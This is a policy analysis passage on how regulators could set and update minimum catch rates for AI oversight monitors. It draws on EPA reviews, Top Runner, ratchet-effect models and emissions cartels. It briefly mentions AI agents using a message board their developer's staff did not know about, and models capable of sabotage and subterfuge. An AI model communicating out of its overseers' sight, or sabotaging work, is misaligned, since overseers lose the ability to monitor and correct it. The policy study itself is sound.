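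### The Clean Air Act's eight-year review

The Clean Air Act uses a formula to set its floors but not to update them. The U.S. Code requires EPA to "review, and revise as necessary" its standards at least every eight years, taking into account developments in practices, processes and control technologies. The D.C. Circuit has three times rejected environmental groups' argument that EPA must recompute the floors during these reviews.

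The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008) concerned 238 facilities that make or use synthetic organic chemicals. EPA had set their standards in 1994, found no significant developments since, and left them unchanged. The court decided in a few sentences that "review, and revise as necessary" could not reasonably mean that EPA had to set the standards anew. It also noted that the environmental groups had not identified any innovation since 1994 that EPA had missed.

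That left room to argue that EPA must compute a new floor if it decides to revise a standard. Environmental groups made this argument in the D.C. Circuit's *Association of Battery Recyclers, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), after EPA cut the lead emissions it allowed from smelters by 90 percent. The judges called the argument "far better developed" than the one in 2008 but held that the earlier decision barred it. They also held that EPA may consider cost when it revises a standard, because the Act forbids this only when EPA sets a floor.

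The question came up again in the D.C. Circuit's *National Association for Surface Finishing v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015), about chrome-plating shops. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, published a brief arguing that every revised standard must satisfy the floor provisions and that the 2013 decision contradicted the statute. Judge Pillard acknowledged that a new floor would presumably be stricter than the old one, and probably stricter than a revision that takes cost into account. But she followed the precedents. She left open whether EPA could recompute floors if it wanted to. (The Supreme Court has since told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so EPA might find such a choice harder to defend now.)

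California required stricter controls on chrome platers than the rest of the country, and its shops had installed them. EPA considered requiring similar controls nationally, which would have meant high-efficiency air filters in most shops, but decided that they cost too much for the small reduction in emissions. The court accepted that decision. If EPA had recomputed the floor instead, any California shops among the cleanest 12 percent would have counted toward it regardless of cost.

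The review can still tighten standards considerably, as it did for lead smelters. EPA also interprets "developments" broadly, to include better performance from existing equipment and lower costs that make a previously rejected option affordable. This definition would be useful for AI oversight, because a critic model that is too expensive to run on every agent's work one year may be cheap enough the next.

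The reviews have often been late. EPA set its standards for lead smelters and chrome platers in 1995 and did not complete the revisions at issue in these cases until 2012. An AI law with the same schedule and delays would get its first update in the 2040s.

### How power plants' limits went down and up again

EPA can also use its discretion to loosen a limit. In 2012 the agency limited the dust from coal-fired power plants, which it uses as a stand-in for toxic metals, to 0.030 pounds per million British thermal units of fuel burned. It reviewed the limit in 2020 and found no need to change it. After a new administration ordered another review, EPA cut the limit to 0.010 in 2024. After the next change of administration, it restored the limit of 0.030, as EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) explains.

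In 2024, EPA used the good performance of most plants as a reason to require the same of the others. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) reports that opponents of the 2026 repeal pointed to the agency's own finding that 93 percent of the industry already met the stricter limit. EPA replied that this performance did not justify the cost, especially since the remaining health risk was low. It had put the highest cancer risk from these metals at 0.3 in a million. It did not argue that plants were unable to control their dust.

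The D.C. Circuit held in 2013 that the review clause does not require EPA to consider public health. EPA now argues that it may consider public health when deciding how much cost is reasonable. Opponents filed a court challenge in March 2026, and Earthjustice, an environmental law group, has published the filing.

A best-available benchmark is meant for the 7 percent of plants that don't already meet the stricter limit, though EPA is right that the limit would achieve little at the rest. The looser limit also lets good performers get worse, since a plant emitting 0.010 can triple its emissions and still comply. If the Act had required EPA to recompute the floor as the average of the best 12 percent, it would have been no higher than 0.010 before any allowance for variation.

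### Europe's reference documents

European regulators also revise their standards through a formal review, but the review leads authorities to reconsider the permit of every plant it covers. The European Commission collects information from governments, industry and environmental groups on what plants achieve and which techniques they use. It then writes a reference document for each industry and adopts the main conclusions, which include binding emission levels. National authorities have four years after publication to reconsider and, where necessary, update the permits of plants whose main activity the conclusions cover.

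The Commission updates these documents slowly. According to an undated summary by EU Monitor, it had updated 13 of the 31 under the European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive (*Directive 2010/75/EU*, 2010). Between updates, the directive requires national authorities to stay informed about new techniques and to make that information public.

The documents also cover emerging techniques, which gives industry some warning of what a later edition might require. Eder and colleagues propose a register of state-of-the-art methods for AI, which could give similar warning by listing promising methods separately. Developers could then start testing a new monitor before it became mandatory.

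### Japan's Top Runner program

Japan bases its energy-efficiency targets for appliances and cars on the most efficient product on sale. It introduced this approach, called Top Runner, in 1998, and the program now covers 32 kinds of product. According to *Top Runner Program* (2015), a brochure from Japan's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, officials measure the products on the market with the industry's help, find the most efficient one, add the improvement they expect from new technology, and choose a deadline three to ten years away. Setting a standard usually takes about a year and a half.

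A manufacturer must meet the target on average across the products it ships in each category in the target year, so individual products can fall short. For example, if the target is 100 and a higher score means better efficiency, a company that sells equal numbers of refrigerators scoring 110 and 90 complies. If a company misses the target, the government can issue a recommendation, publicize the failure, order an improvement and finally impose a fine of up to a million yen (Kim 2025, *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan*). That is a small sum for a large manufacturer, so publicity may matter more.

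Most products have improved by more than officials expected. ECCJ's *Top Runner Program Outcomes* (2006), from Japan's Energy Conservation Center, gives the early results, and Kim gives later ones:

| Product and period | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Televisions, 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Refrigerators, 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Refrigerators, 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
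| Passenger vehicles, 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Copying machines, 1997–2006 | 30.9% | 72.5% |
| Small wall-mounted air conditioners, 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |

Kim's presentation says that every category exceeded expectations, but its own figures show that small air conditioners did not. It is also unclear from the results how much of the improvement the program caused. Manufacturers might have made better refrigerators without the program, and targets that an industry beats by a factor of two may have been too easy.

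Top Runner doesn't guarantee regular updates either. Japan went 15 years without revising its targets for household air conditioners, according to The Nation Thailand's *Japan to revise energy-saving targets for air conditioners* (2021). The new targets, which the IEA's *Top Runner Programme* dates to 2022, apply from fiscal years 2027 and 2029. A company that had met the old target had no further legal reason to improve before the new targets applied.

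The program deals with proprietary technology indirectly. Officials leave out "specialty goods" when they look for the best product. These include custom-made products, products that a company probably sells at a loss to improve its image, and products whose safety or reliability is still unproven. They also include products that use a technology with a very small market share and an uncertain future. If such a product set the target, manufacturers that use the ordinary technology might have to leave the market. But officials still consider the excluded technology when they estimate how much everyone could improve by the deadline. An expensive product with advanced technology normally stays in the same category as the others, to encourage manufacturers to sell more of it.

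In the five-developer example, a Top Runner target would start from Developer A's score of 90. If the regulator expected three points of progress, every developer would have to average 93 across its deployments by a date several years away. D and E's low scores would not affect the target. But if A's score depended on a monitor that only A could build, the regulator might exclude that score as a specialty, start from B's score of 80, and perhaps add some points for what A had shown to be possible.

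### Recomputing the floor for five developers

Suppose instead that the law requires the regulator to recompute the average at fixed intervals. Developers below the floor improve just enough to meet it, and those above it stay where they are.

| Calculation | Scores at the time | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 80, 70, 50, 40 | 66 |
| 2 | 90, 80, 70, 66, 66 | 74.4 |
| 3 | 90, 80, 74.4, 74.4, 74.4 | 78.6 |
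| 4 | 90, 80, 78.6, 78.6, 78.6 | 81.2 |
| 5 | 90, 81.2, 81.2, 81.2, 81.2 | 82.9 |

From the fifth calculation on, the gap between the floor and A's score shrinks by a fifth each time, and the floor comes within one point of 90 at the fourteenth. Nobody has to invent anything for this, because A could already catch 90 percent at the start. The other four only have to match A, if they can find a way.

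How fast the floor moves depends heavily on how often the regulator recalculates it. The fourteenth calculation would come 104 years after the first if the regulator recalculated every eight years, but six and a half years after if it did so every six months. A regulator that wanted the rest of the industry to reach A's level sooner could use A's score as a target with a deadline, as Japan would.

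The benchmark stops rising if the leading companies weaken their oversight. Suppose D and E improve to 66 after the first calculation, while A, B and C cut their spending on oversight until they also score 66. The average is still 66, so recalculating it does not raise the benchmark. All five companies comply, but the best oversight in the industry now misses 34 percent of planted errors instead of 10 percent.

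If only A relaxes, the next floor is 69.6, and later floors rise toward B's score of 80. The floor can therefore approach only the score of the best developer that maintains its performance. Companies may have a reason to relax if good scores bring stricter floors.

### How often to update a rule for AI

AI models change much faster than smelters or refrigerators. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and counts a model as able to complete it if the model succeeds half the time.

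At that pace, task length would double nearly seven times in two years, an increase of about a hundredfold. The slightly slower pace that Trout and colleagues estimate would still give a 64-fold increase. At METR's pace, task length would double five times in the year and a half that Japan needs to set one target. It would double almost 27 times over an eight-year review cycle, but the trend isn't useful for predicting that far ahead.

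Oversight doesn't necessarily get harder as fast as tasks get longer, and overseers can use the better models too. But a benchmark that a regulator computed from hour-long agent tasks may be a poor measure of oversight on week-long ones, so the regulator would need to update the planted errors even if the required catch rate stayed the same.

Frequent changes to the required rate would burden developers. Suppose a developer needs nine months to build a better monitor, test it and train the staff who respond to its alarms. If the required rate changes every six months, a developer that starts working toward 74.4 will have to meet 78.6 before it has finished. It might respond with quick fixes that raise its score on the test, or keep replacing monitors before its staff have learned to use them well.

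The benefit also shrinks with each round. In the example, the second calculation raises the floor by 8.4 points and the fifth by less than two. Every round still requires the regulator to run tests and developers to prove that they comply. A large company could spread its compliance costs over many more customers than a small one, so the updates could favor companies that were already ahead.

Regulators also risk setting deadlines that nobody can meet. EPA tightened its rules for steel mills in 2024, then extended several of the 2025 and 2026 deadlines, including those for leaks and slag processing. Environmental groups sued, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the extensions in July 2026 because EPA had reasonably explained that problems with the standards made the original deadlines technologically infeasible, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection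 Agency* (2026). A law that updated automatically would need a way to grant such extensions.

A sensible compromise would be to measure practice more often than the legal requirement changes. The regulator could publish a new average every six months to show developers where the floor was heading, but make a new floor binding only once a year and with a year's notice. It could also ignore small movements, since with 1,000 planted errors per developer, chance alone could move the five-firm average by about 1.2 points either way. A rise of half a point would not justify making developers update their compliance documents.

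### When developers lower their own standards

Developers have planned for the possibility of weakening their safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a system with highly dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

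Anthropic's policy had a similar clause before version 3.0. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that it would add little to a risk that already existed. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind was less specific in its February 2025 framework, warning that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did.

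In February 2026 Anthropic went further and removed its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Its policy now presents some safeguards as recommendations for the industry. For example, Singhal notes that it recommends an industry standard of making a strong argument that models with a moderate capacity for autonomy and subterfuge will not carry out catastrophic sabotage.

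Critics replied that Anthropic was helping to create the race it used as a justification. A statement organized by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 said the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers cited the February decision.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a company acting alone, since a pause by one developer doesn't stop the others. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, and that is when Anthropic no longer wants to be bound. This is a good argument for a legal minimum, because if every developer has to meet it, a careful company can keep its safeguards without worrying that a competitor will gain by having none.

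In the five-developer example, a clause like OpenAI's would let Developer A cite D's score of 50 and, if A met the other conditions, lower its own score from 90 to 51. A legal minimum of 66 would prevent A from dropping below 66 and would also require D to improve. But if A did drop to 66, B and C might lower their scores too.

The wording of an open-ended clause also affects what happens when developers lower their standards. Under the Code of Practice, best practice would weaken if all the providers came to accept weaker monitoring, but the state of the art, as Eder and colleagues read the Code, would not. It would still include a method that outside experts had checked, even after the companies stopped using that method, as long as the method still worked on newer models.

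### A rule against lowering the floor

Legislators could require each new floor to be at least as strict as the last. The regulator would recompute the average and adopt it only if it was higher than the existing floor.

Such a rule would prevent the floor from falling when the pool changes. If Developer A left the market, the average of the other four original scores would be 60, although nobody's oversight had become worse. The rule would keep the floor at 66. It would also stop a new administration from relaxing the requirement while most of the industry met it. Under it, the EPA could not have restored the power plants' old dust limit just because it had changed its mind about the cost.

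But the rule would protect only what had already become law, so the leaders, A, B and C, could still fall back from 90 to 66. To preserve their better performance, the regulator would have to raise the floor before their scores fell, or forbid each developer to fall below its own past score. The second option would be harsh on companies that had done well, and would give them another reason not to show their best work.

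A ban on lowering the floor would also preserve mistakes. EPA's 2024 rule cut the mercury limit for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal, from 4.0 to 1.2 pounds per trillion British thermal units. EPA now says the limit is not achievable across the different boilers and fuels these plants use. Hart-Curran reports that the agency blamed data from two unrepresentative facilities. Opponents disagree, saying existing filters capture mercury efficiently. If EPA is right, a strict ban would have left plants with a limit they could not meet.

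With AI, scores can fall even when oversight hasn't changed. Suppose all five developers catch 66 percent of planted errors this year. Next year their models make subtler mistakes, and the same monitors catch only 56 percent. Recomputing the floor automatically would lower it to 56 percent, while a ban on lowering it would put all five developers in breach.

The regulator could tell the two kinds of decline apart by keeping copies of last year's monitors and running them on this year's errors. If the old monitors also score 56, the test has become ten points harder and the developers have not weakened their oversight. If the old monitors still score 66, the developers have weakened it. The law could allow a lower number only in the first case, or if the regulator proved the old number came from bad data.

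Even a justified reduction would let more errors through. A developer using the same monitor on a more capable model would miss 44 percent of planted errors instead of 34 percent and still comply. The regulator might therefore allow the lower benchmark only for a limited time, so that developers would have to build better monitors or restrict what the new models could do.

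## Why a leading developer might hold back or hide a better method

A developer whose results help set the benchmark has some control over its own future obligations. Developer A, which catches 90 percent of planted errors in the five-developer example, might not want the regulator to ever learn about a new monitor that catches 95 percent. Or it might want the regulator to know at once, because a stricter rule would cost its competitors more than A. Economists have modeled both incentives. In other industries, some companies have agreed not to compete on cleaner technology, while others have lobbied for rules that their rivals would struggle to meet.

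### Not developing, not deploying, not reporting and not measuring

A developer can keep a better oversight method out of the benchmark by deciding not to develop it, or by developing it and leaving it unused. It can also use the method without telling the regulator, or use it without ever measuring how well it works, which leaves the developer with no result to report.

The harm depends on what A does with the new monitor. If A never builds it, or builds it and leaves it switched off, its overseers still miss ten in every hundred planted errors instead of five. If A uses the monitor secretly, its own models are better supervised, but the benchmark stays where it was and competitors don't find out that 95 percent is possible. If A never measures the monitor, even A can't tell whether it works, and its staff may trust it too much, like the supervisors in *Looks Fine to Me*.

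A regulator's chances of noticing also depend on what A does. An unannounced test with planted errors would detect a monitor that A was using but had not reported. To find a monitor that A had developed but was not using, the regulator would need access to A's internal research documents. If A had never done the research, there would be no documents to find, and A could say that its engineers had more urgent work.

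Failing to measure is hard to punish and sometimes advantageous. Because EPA's formula sets looser limits when there are fewer test runs, an owner who planned to build more plants would have a good reason to test the best existing one as rarely as the law allowed.

### The ratchet effect in two periods

Economists first studied this problem in centrally planned economies. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance to set future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning". A factory manager has to weigh the reward for a good year against the harder target that will follow. The resulting incentive to perform below one's ability is the ratchet effect.

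*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner who does not know how productive a factory is and cannot promise to keep the factory's targets unchanged. The example below uses a cost formula from the paper with invented numbers. Making y units costs a less productive factory y²/2 dollars and a more productive one y²/4. The planner pays $10 for every unit above a quota of 5.

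A weak factory does best by making 10 units. It receives $50, spends $50 and breaks even. The planner intends this, because paying more would cost the public money. An able factory does best by making 20 units. It receives $150, spends $100 and keeps $50. But the planner now knows that the factory is able and raises its quota to 10, so next year the same 20 units bring in only $100, leaving no profit.

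The able factory could instead make 10 units in the first year, as a weak one would. It would receive $50 and spend $25. A planner who took it for a weak factory would leave the quota at 5, and the factory could make 20 units in the second year, because no later quota would depend on that year's output.

| Able factory's choice | Profit in year 1 | Profit in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show its ability | $50 | $0 | $50 |
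| Hide its ability, then use it | $25 | $50 | $75 |

The manager gains from hiding the better method as long as a dollar of next year's profit is worth more than 50 cents to them today. Society loses ten units of output that would have been worth more than they cost the factory to make.

A planner who expected this would not accept 10 units as proof of weakness. In the model, such a planner offers a lower bonus in the second year, so an able factory gains less from having hidden its ability. Depending on the model's numbers, able factories always hide, never hide, or sometimes hide.

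The planner could avoid the problem by announcing both years' terms at the start and keeping to them. Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner who can make such a commitment is never worse off for it. But a new planner may not feel bound by a predecessor's promise, and the planner may learn things that make the old terms look foolish. Regulators have the same difficulty. EPA, for example, has changed its limit on dust from power plants. Freixas and colleagues expect the effect in other areas too, including pollution control and office work, where an efficient typist "quickly becomes overloaded with work".

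### How much a good score costs the developer

The strength of the ratchet effect would depend on which statistic the regulator used to set the floor. If the floor is the average score of all five developers, a rise in A's score from 90 to 95 lifts the floor from 66 to 67. For each point any developer in the pool gains, the floor rises by a fifth of a point, so the developer's margin above the floor grows by four-fifths of a point. A is so far above the floor that this rise hardly matters to it.

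If the best score becomes everyone's minimum, developer A keeps no advantage from its better method. Its score of 95 percent also becomes its own legal requirement, so it would break the law in any year when its monitor did slightly worse.

*Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, a 2016 laboratory experiment, supports the distinction between individual and collective targets. Participants did a real task for piece rates, knowing that high output could bring higher expectations later. When the experimenters judged each person separately, participants held back strongly. When the experimenters judged the group's combined output, participants held back very little, because anyone who worked slowly lost pay while the whole group shared the benefit of an easier target. But participants held back again once they could talk to each other.

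A benchmark based on the industry average resembles the group condition, though the heads of five AI companies can talk to each other. They could all gain by agreeing not to improve their oversight methods.

Competition can also weaken the ratchet effect. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in experiments without labor market competition, and adding competition nearly eliminated them. The comparison with regulation is loose because workers can move to an employer who treats them better, but a developer can't easily escape a regulator while still selling in its market.

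A rising target does not always discourage effort either. *The Ratchet Effect*, an accounting study, uses nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019. Managers' targets rose after good years, but the managers found the new targets less difficult, and the study rejects the ratchet hypothesis on that basis. The finding was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible. A developer that has improved its monitor may likewise find next year's higher floor easier to meet than last year's. However, the evidence concerns managers inside companies, and a company usually has more reason than a regulator to keep a good performer content.

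### Puller's model of innovation and regulation

A leading developer may also gain from a stricter rule. If complying costs its competitors more than it costs the leader, the leader can win customers from them or charge higher prices. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, modeled this incentive together with the ratchet effect to see which would be stronger.

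The game has four steps:

1. The regulator sets a standard, such as a percentage cut in pollution per unit of output.
2. Each firm decides how much to spend on making compliance cheaper.
3. The regulator sees what the firms have invented and may change the standard.
4. The firms compete for customers, with costs that depend on the final standard and on what each has invented.

A regulator with "commitment" skips step 3 and keeps the original standard. Without commitment, the regulator chooses whatever standard is best for society at that point, usually a stricter one if compliance has become cheaper.

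At step 2, a firm keeps innovating until the gain from a little more innovation equals the loss:

own cost saving + higher costs for rivals = ratchet effect + spillover + research cost

Both terms on the left benefit the firm. Innovation lowers its own compliance costs, and the stricter standard that follows raises its rivals' costs. On the right, the ratchet effect is the stricter standard's cost to the innovating firm, and spillover is the harm the firm suffers when its know-how leaks and makes compliance cheaper for rivals. If the standard never responded to innovation, the ratchet effect and the higher costs for rivals would disappear, and the firm would face an ordinary decision about research.

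To get numbers, Puller had to choose specific formulas. In his main example, complying with the standard adds this much to the cost of each unit:

0.15x + 0.09x² − 0.25xI

Here x is the share of pollution that the firm must eliminate and I is its innovation. Research costs 0.4I², and each unit's pollution, if uncontrolled, does 0.40 of harm. With a standard of x = 0.97, innovation of I = 0.08 lowers the compliance cost from about 0.23 to 0.21 per unit. For comparison, no customer would pay more than 1 for the product.

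| Market and regulator | Innovation | Pollution cut per unit | Share of possible welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, with commitment | 0.12 | 90% | 98% |
| One firm, no commitment | 0.00 | 77% | 83% |
| Two firms, with commitment | 0.10 | 98% | 100% |
| Two firms, no commitment | 0.08 | 97% | 99% |

The welfare gain is measured against having no regulation, and 100 percent is the gain that a planner who controlled both the standard and the research could achieve.

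A monopolist doesn't innovate when the regulator can't commit to a standard in advance. It has no rivals that a stricter standard would burden, so such a standard only hurts it. With two firms, the regulator's inability to commit makes little difference, because if one firm held back, the other could innovate, bring about a stricter standard and leave the first with higher costs.

That result depends on the innovator keeping most of its know-how to itself. When 40 percent of each firm's know-how leaks to the other, innovation without commitment falls from 0.08 to 0.04. At 80 percent it is zero, as it was for the monopolist. At 20 percent, however, welfare is very slightly higher than with no leak, presumably because both firms benefit from each other's research.

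The two firms in the table are identical, but Puller also considered a pair in which one can comply more cheaply. If its advantage is small, it has almost no reason to innovate more, because the regulator eases the standard to keep the weaker firm competitive. If its advantage is large, it innovates heavily and gets a standard so strict that the weaker firm leaves the market. Over part of this range, the lower-cost firm innovates more when the regulator can't commit to a standard in advance than when it can. If the weaker firm's costs are higher still, the regulator doesn't regulate at all.

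### What the model leaves out

Puller solved the examples numerically and did not try to generalize from them, because the results are sensitive to the formulas and numbers he chose. He also did not test the model against data, and noted that it would be hard to find comparable firms that differ in whether they can influence their regulation.

Everyone in the model has complete information, so the regulator always sees what the firms have invented. The model therefore covers whether firms develop better methods, but not whether they conceal the ones they develop. This is a serious limitation for AI oversight, where much of the work happens out of sight.

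The firms can also meet any standard if they spend enough, and innovation only lowers the cost, so the regulator still gets about nine-tenths of the possible welfare gain from two firms that invent nothing. In AI oversight, if nobody knows how to catch a certain kind of sabotage, spending more on existing methods may not help, so lost innovation would probably do more damage than one would expect from these figures.

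A regulator using a best-available benchmark is closer to Puller's regulator without commitment, even if a formula fully determines the benchmark. The formula commits the regulator to a procedure, but the standard still moves when a developer innovates. Unlike Puller's regulator, though, a regulator bound by a Clean Air Act floor could not ease the standard to keep a weaker competitor in business. An efficient developer could therefore use the formula to hurt its rivals where a regulator with discretion would stop it.

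### If oversight methods are easy to copy

Competitors can copy some oversight methods almost entirely once a developer describes them. After OpenAI explained that its new monitor reads an agent's entire sequence of actions, any competitor could try the same thing. Other methods, such as CriticGPT, are harder to copy because a rival would have to rebuild them around its own model. Nobody appears to have estimated what share of the know-how reaches competitors, and it probably varies widely between methods.

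The argument for a best-available benchmark assumes that competitors can adopt the leader's method and that the leader will keep improving. These assumptions conflict. In Puller's model, the leader innovates largely because competitors can't adopt its method cheaply. If oversight methods are easy to copy, every developer can meet the standard, but the leader has less reason to raise it. Methods that are harder to copy give the leader more reason to innovate, but some competitors may then fail to meet the standard.

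Measuring results instead of prescribing methods reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Competitors could comply by reaching the required catch rate in their own way, perhaps by paying for more human review. They would spend more than the leader, which would give the leader its advantage.

Developers also have reasons to improve oversight that are not in the model. A company whose agents delete a customer's files will lose business whatever the law requires. If reasons like this are strong enough, leading developers might keep improving their methods even if everyone copies them.

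### Carmakers that agreed not to compete

A firm that holds back alone risks losing its lead to a competitor. Firms can remove this risk by all agreeing to hold back.

In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on such equipment from others. TIME reported that the case focused on a part costing $5 to $10 that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine. The government said the companies could have installed it a year earlier but agreed to wait. It also said that executives had falsely called it "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and that they changed course only because outside firms had developed similar devices.

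The companies denied wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the accusations were true. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, records that a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment. The companies settled but refused to admit liability. An admission would have helped the many cities and states that wanted to sue them for damages.

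The settlement terms suggest how such an agreement might work. The *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982), which later revised those terms, barred the companies from agreeing to delay pollution controls. It also barred them from agreeing to withhold individual statements from the agencies that set emission standards, so a company with a better device would remain free to tell the regulator about it. If the companies agreed to restrict publicity about their research, they had to send the Justice Department a copy of the agreement. Joint research remained legal. The revised terms expired after five years.

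The evidence is stronger in a European case, because the companies acknowledged their conduct. Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a urea solution that breaks down nitrogen oxides. A car with a bigger tank can use more of it between refills. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) describes how Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, coordinated their tank sizes and the distances between refills from June 2009 to October 2014. They also exchanged information about their cars' expected AdBlue use. The Commission concluded that this conduct could limit exhaust cleaning beyond what the law required and hold back technical development.

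Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) that the companies had technology that could reduce emissions further than the law required. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Volkswagen's share was about €502 million and BMW's about €373 million, according to DieselNet. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel.

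BMW disputes that customers suffered. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, it says it consistently built tanks well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission recognized this. If so, at least one participant kept competing in practice while discussing limits with its rivals. The Commission's case did not depend on whether the agreement had worked.

The European Commission objected to only some of the carmakers' cooperation. It saw no reason to pursue, for example, their work on a standard filler neck or on minimum quality requirements that each company remained free to exceed. It also left alone their joint position on future emissions laws, as long as they did not use it to coordinate their conduct in the market. By similar reasoning, AI developers could probably agree on a common format for test transcripts, but an agreement that none of them would catch more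 than 80 percent of planted errors would be a cartel.

A third case is about reporting. Ten carmakers admitted that they had agreed not to advertise that a car was more recyclable than the legal minimum of 85 percent, according to *Car industry settles competition law case* by the CMA, Britain's competition authority. Most of them took part from 2002 to 2017. The stated aim of their written agreement was to "avoid a competitive race", and some companies complained when others broke it.

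The CMA fined the carmakers and two trade associations nearly £78 million for this and for a separate agreement not to pay recycling firms. It said such conduct could reduce companies' incentive to invest in greener technology, but made no finding on whether the conduct had affected competition or customers. The European Commission fined companies about €458 million over the same affair, as Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* reports.

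These cases are good evidence that competitors will agree not to exceed a legal minimum. They are weaker evidence of the ratchet effect, because the European and British authorities treated the agreements as ways for the companies to avoid competing with each other, not to avoid stricter laws. The American accusations, which were never proven, are closer to the ratchet effect because they included misleading the public about what was technically possible.

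### Companies that wanted stricter rules

According to Puller, Whirlpool spent heavily on designing more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter American efficiency standards. A vice president of its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool believed regulations could "be used to their competitive advantage". The Department of Energy worried that requiring other firms to match the most efficient one might raise antitrust concerns. A regulator that set a benchmark from one AI developer's score would have to worry about antitrust too.

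DuPont had dominated the market for chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer, until smaller producers entered and prices fell. DuPont invested more than $400 million in substitutes, supported the international limits in the Montreal Protocol, and announced that it would start phasing out chlorofluorocarbons a year early. The smaller producers were far behind with their substitutes. The head of the UN's environment program said of the negotiations that "it was all who was going to gain an edge over who".

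In both examples, the results were good even if the companies were also pursuing an advantage: refrigerators became more efficient, and the world stopped making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The evidence about the companies' motives comes mostly from competitors, officials and analysts. A company might also sincerely think that a rule it can meet is a good rule.

Unocal, an oil company, told regulators about its method but didn't tell them it intended to charge others for using it. It filed for a patent on cleaner-burning gasoline in December 1990, while California was writing new fuel standards. In June 1991 it gave the state's air regulator some research suggesting that refiners could make such fuel fairly cheaply. In November 1991 California adopted standards that overlapped with the pending patent. Unocal then amended an application to match the standards more closely.

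Unocal did not announce the patent or its plan to collect royalties until January 1995, about a year and a half before the standards took effect. Other refiners sued and lost, and courts allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from those that infringed. The Federal Trade Commission brought a complaint over Unocal's silence in 2003. Unocal agreed to stop enforcing the patents in 2005, when Chevron bought the company.

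An AI developer could do something similar by recommending a monitoring method on which it had a patent pending, or one that worked well only with its own models. A regulator that heard only about the method's excellent results could end up writing a rule that forced every other developer to buy from the first. Before adopting a recommended method, the regulator would need to ask who owned it.

A company can also gain from a strict rule without inventing anything. In the 1980s, Chrysler had already stopped making many of its large cars, so it favored a higher fuel economy standard than General Motors and Ford did. A developer that sold only chatbots might likewise support demanding rules for coding agents.

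### What AI developers publish and withhold

AI developers publish a good deal about their oversight methods. For example, OpenAI published CriticGPT's method, results and false alarms, as well as how long the company needs to halt a research job. But it did not publish a catch rate for its newer monitor of agents' action sequences.

Companies also give reasons for withholding information. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring that reasoning. California's SB 53 lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and generally requires them to describe and justify what they removed. Avoiding a stricter rule is not one of the permitted grounds, so a company with that motive would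 have to give another reason.

What a developer withholds, and from whom, can be more informative than the reason it gives:

| Motive | What the developer would hide | Whom it would mainly hide it from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a stricter rule | Good results | The regulator |
| Trade secrecy | How the method works | Competitors |
| Security | Weak points and details that help people or models evade oversight | Attackers, and so the public |
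| Reputation | Bad results and incidents | Customers, investors and the press |

A developer worried about trade secrets could publish its score without disclosing its method. One worried about security could give the regulator everything in confidence, which is roughly what signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to do. Only a developer trying to avoid a stricter rule has a reason to hide a good score from a regulator that will keep it confidential.

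OpenAI's omission of a catch rate does not fit that pattern, because the company publicized the improvement. It may have thought that a percentage from a small set of replayed cases would mislead people, look bad, or help someone evade the monitor. The omission alone doesn't show which reason applied, and it is not evidence of concealment from regulators.

OpenAI's employees didn't know that its agents were using a message board, which is an example of a developer not measuring. Monitoring only the riskiest workloads was a poor decision in hindsight, but a company can make that decision without thinking about regulation.

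No AI law yet calculates a minimum from developers' scores, so a developer that publishes an excellent result does not automatically face a stricter requirement. Disclosures made under current law are therefore weak evidence of how developers would behave once their scores were used to set the minimum.

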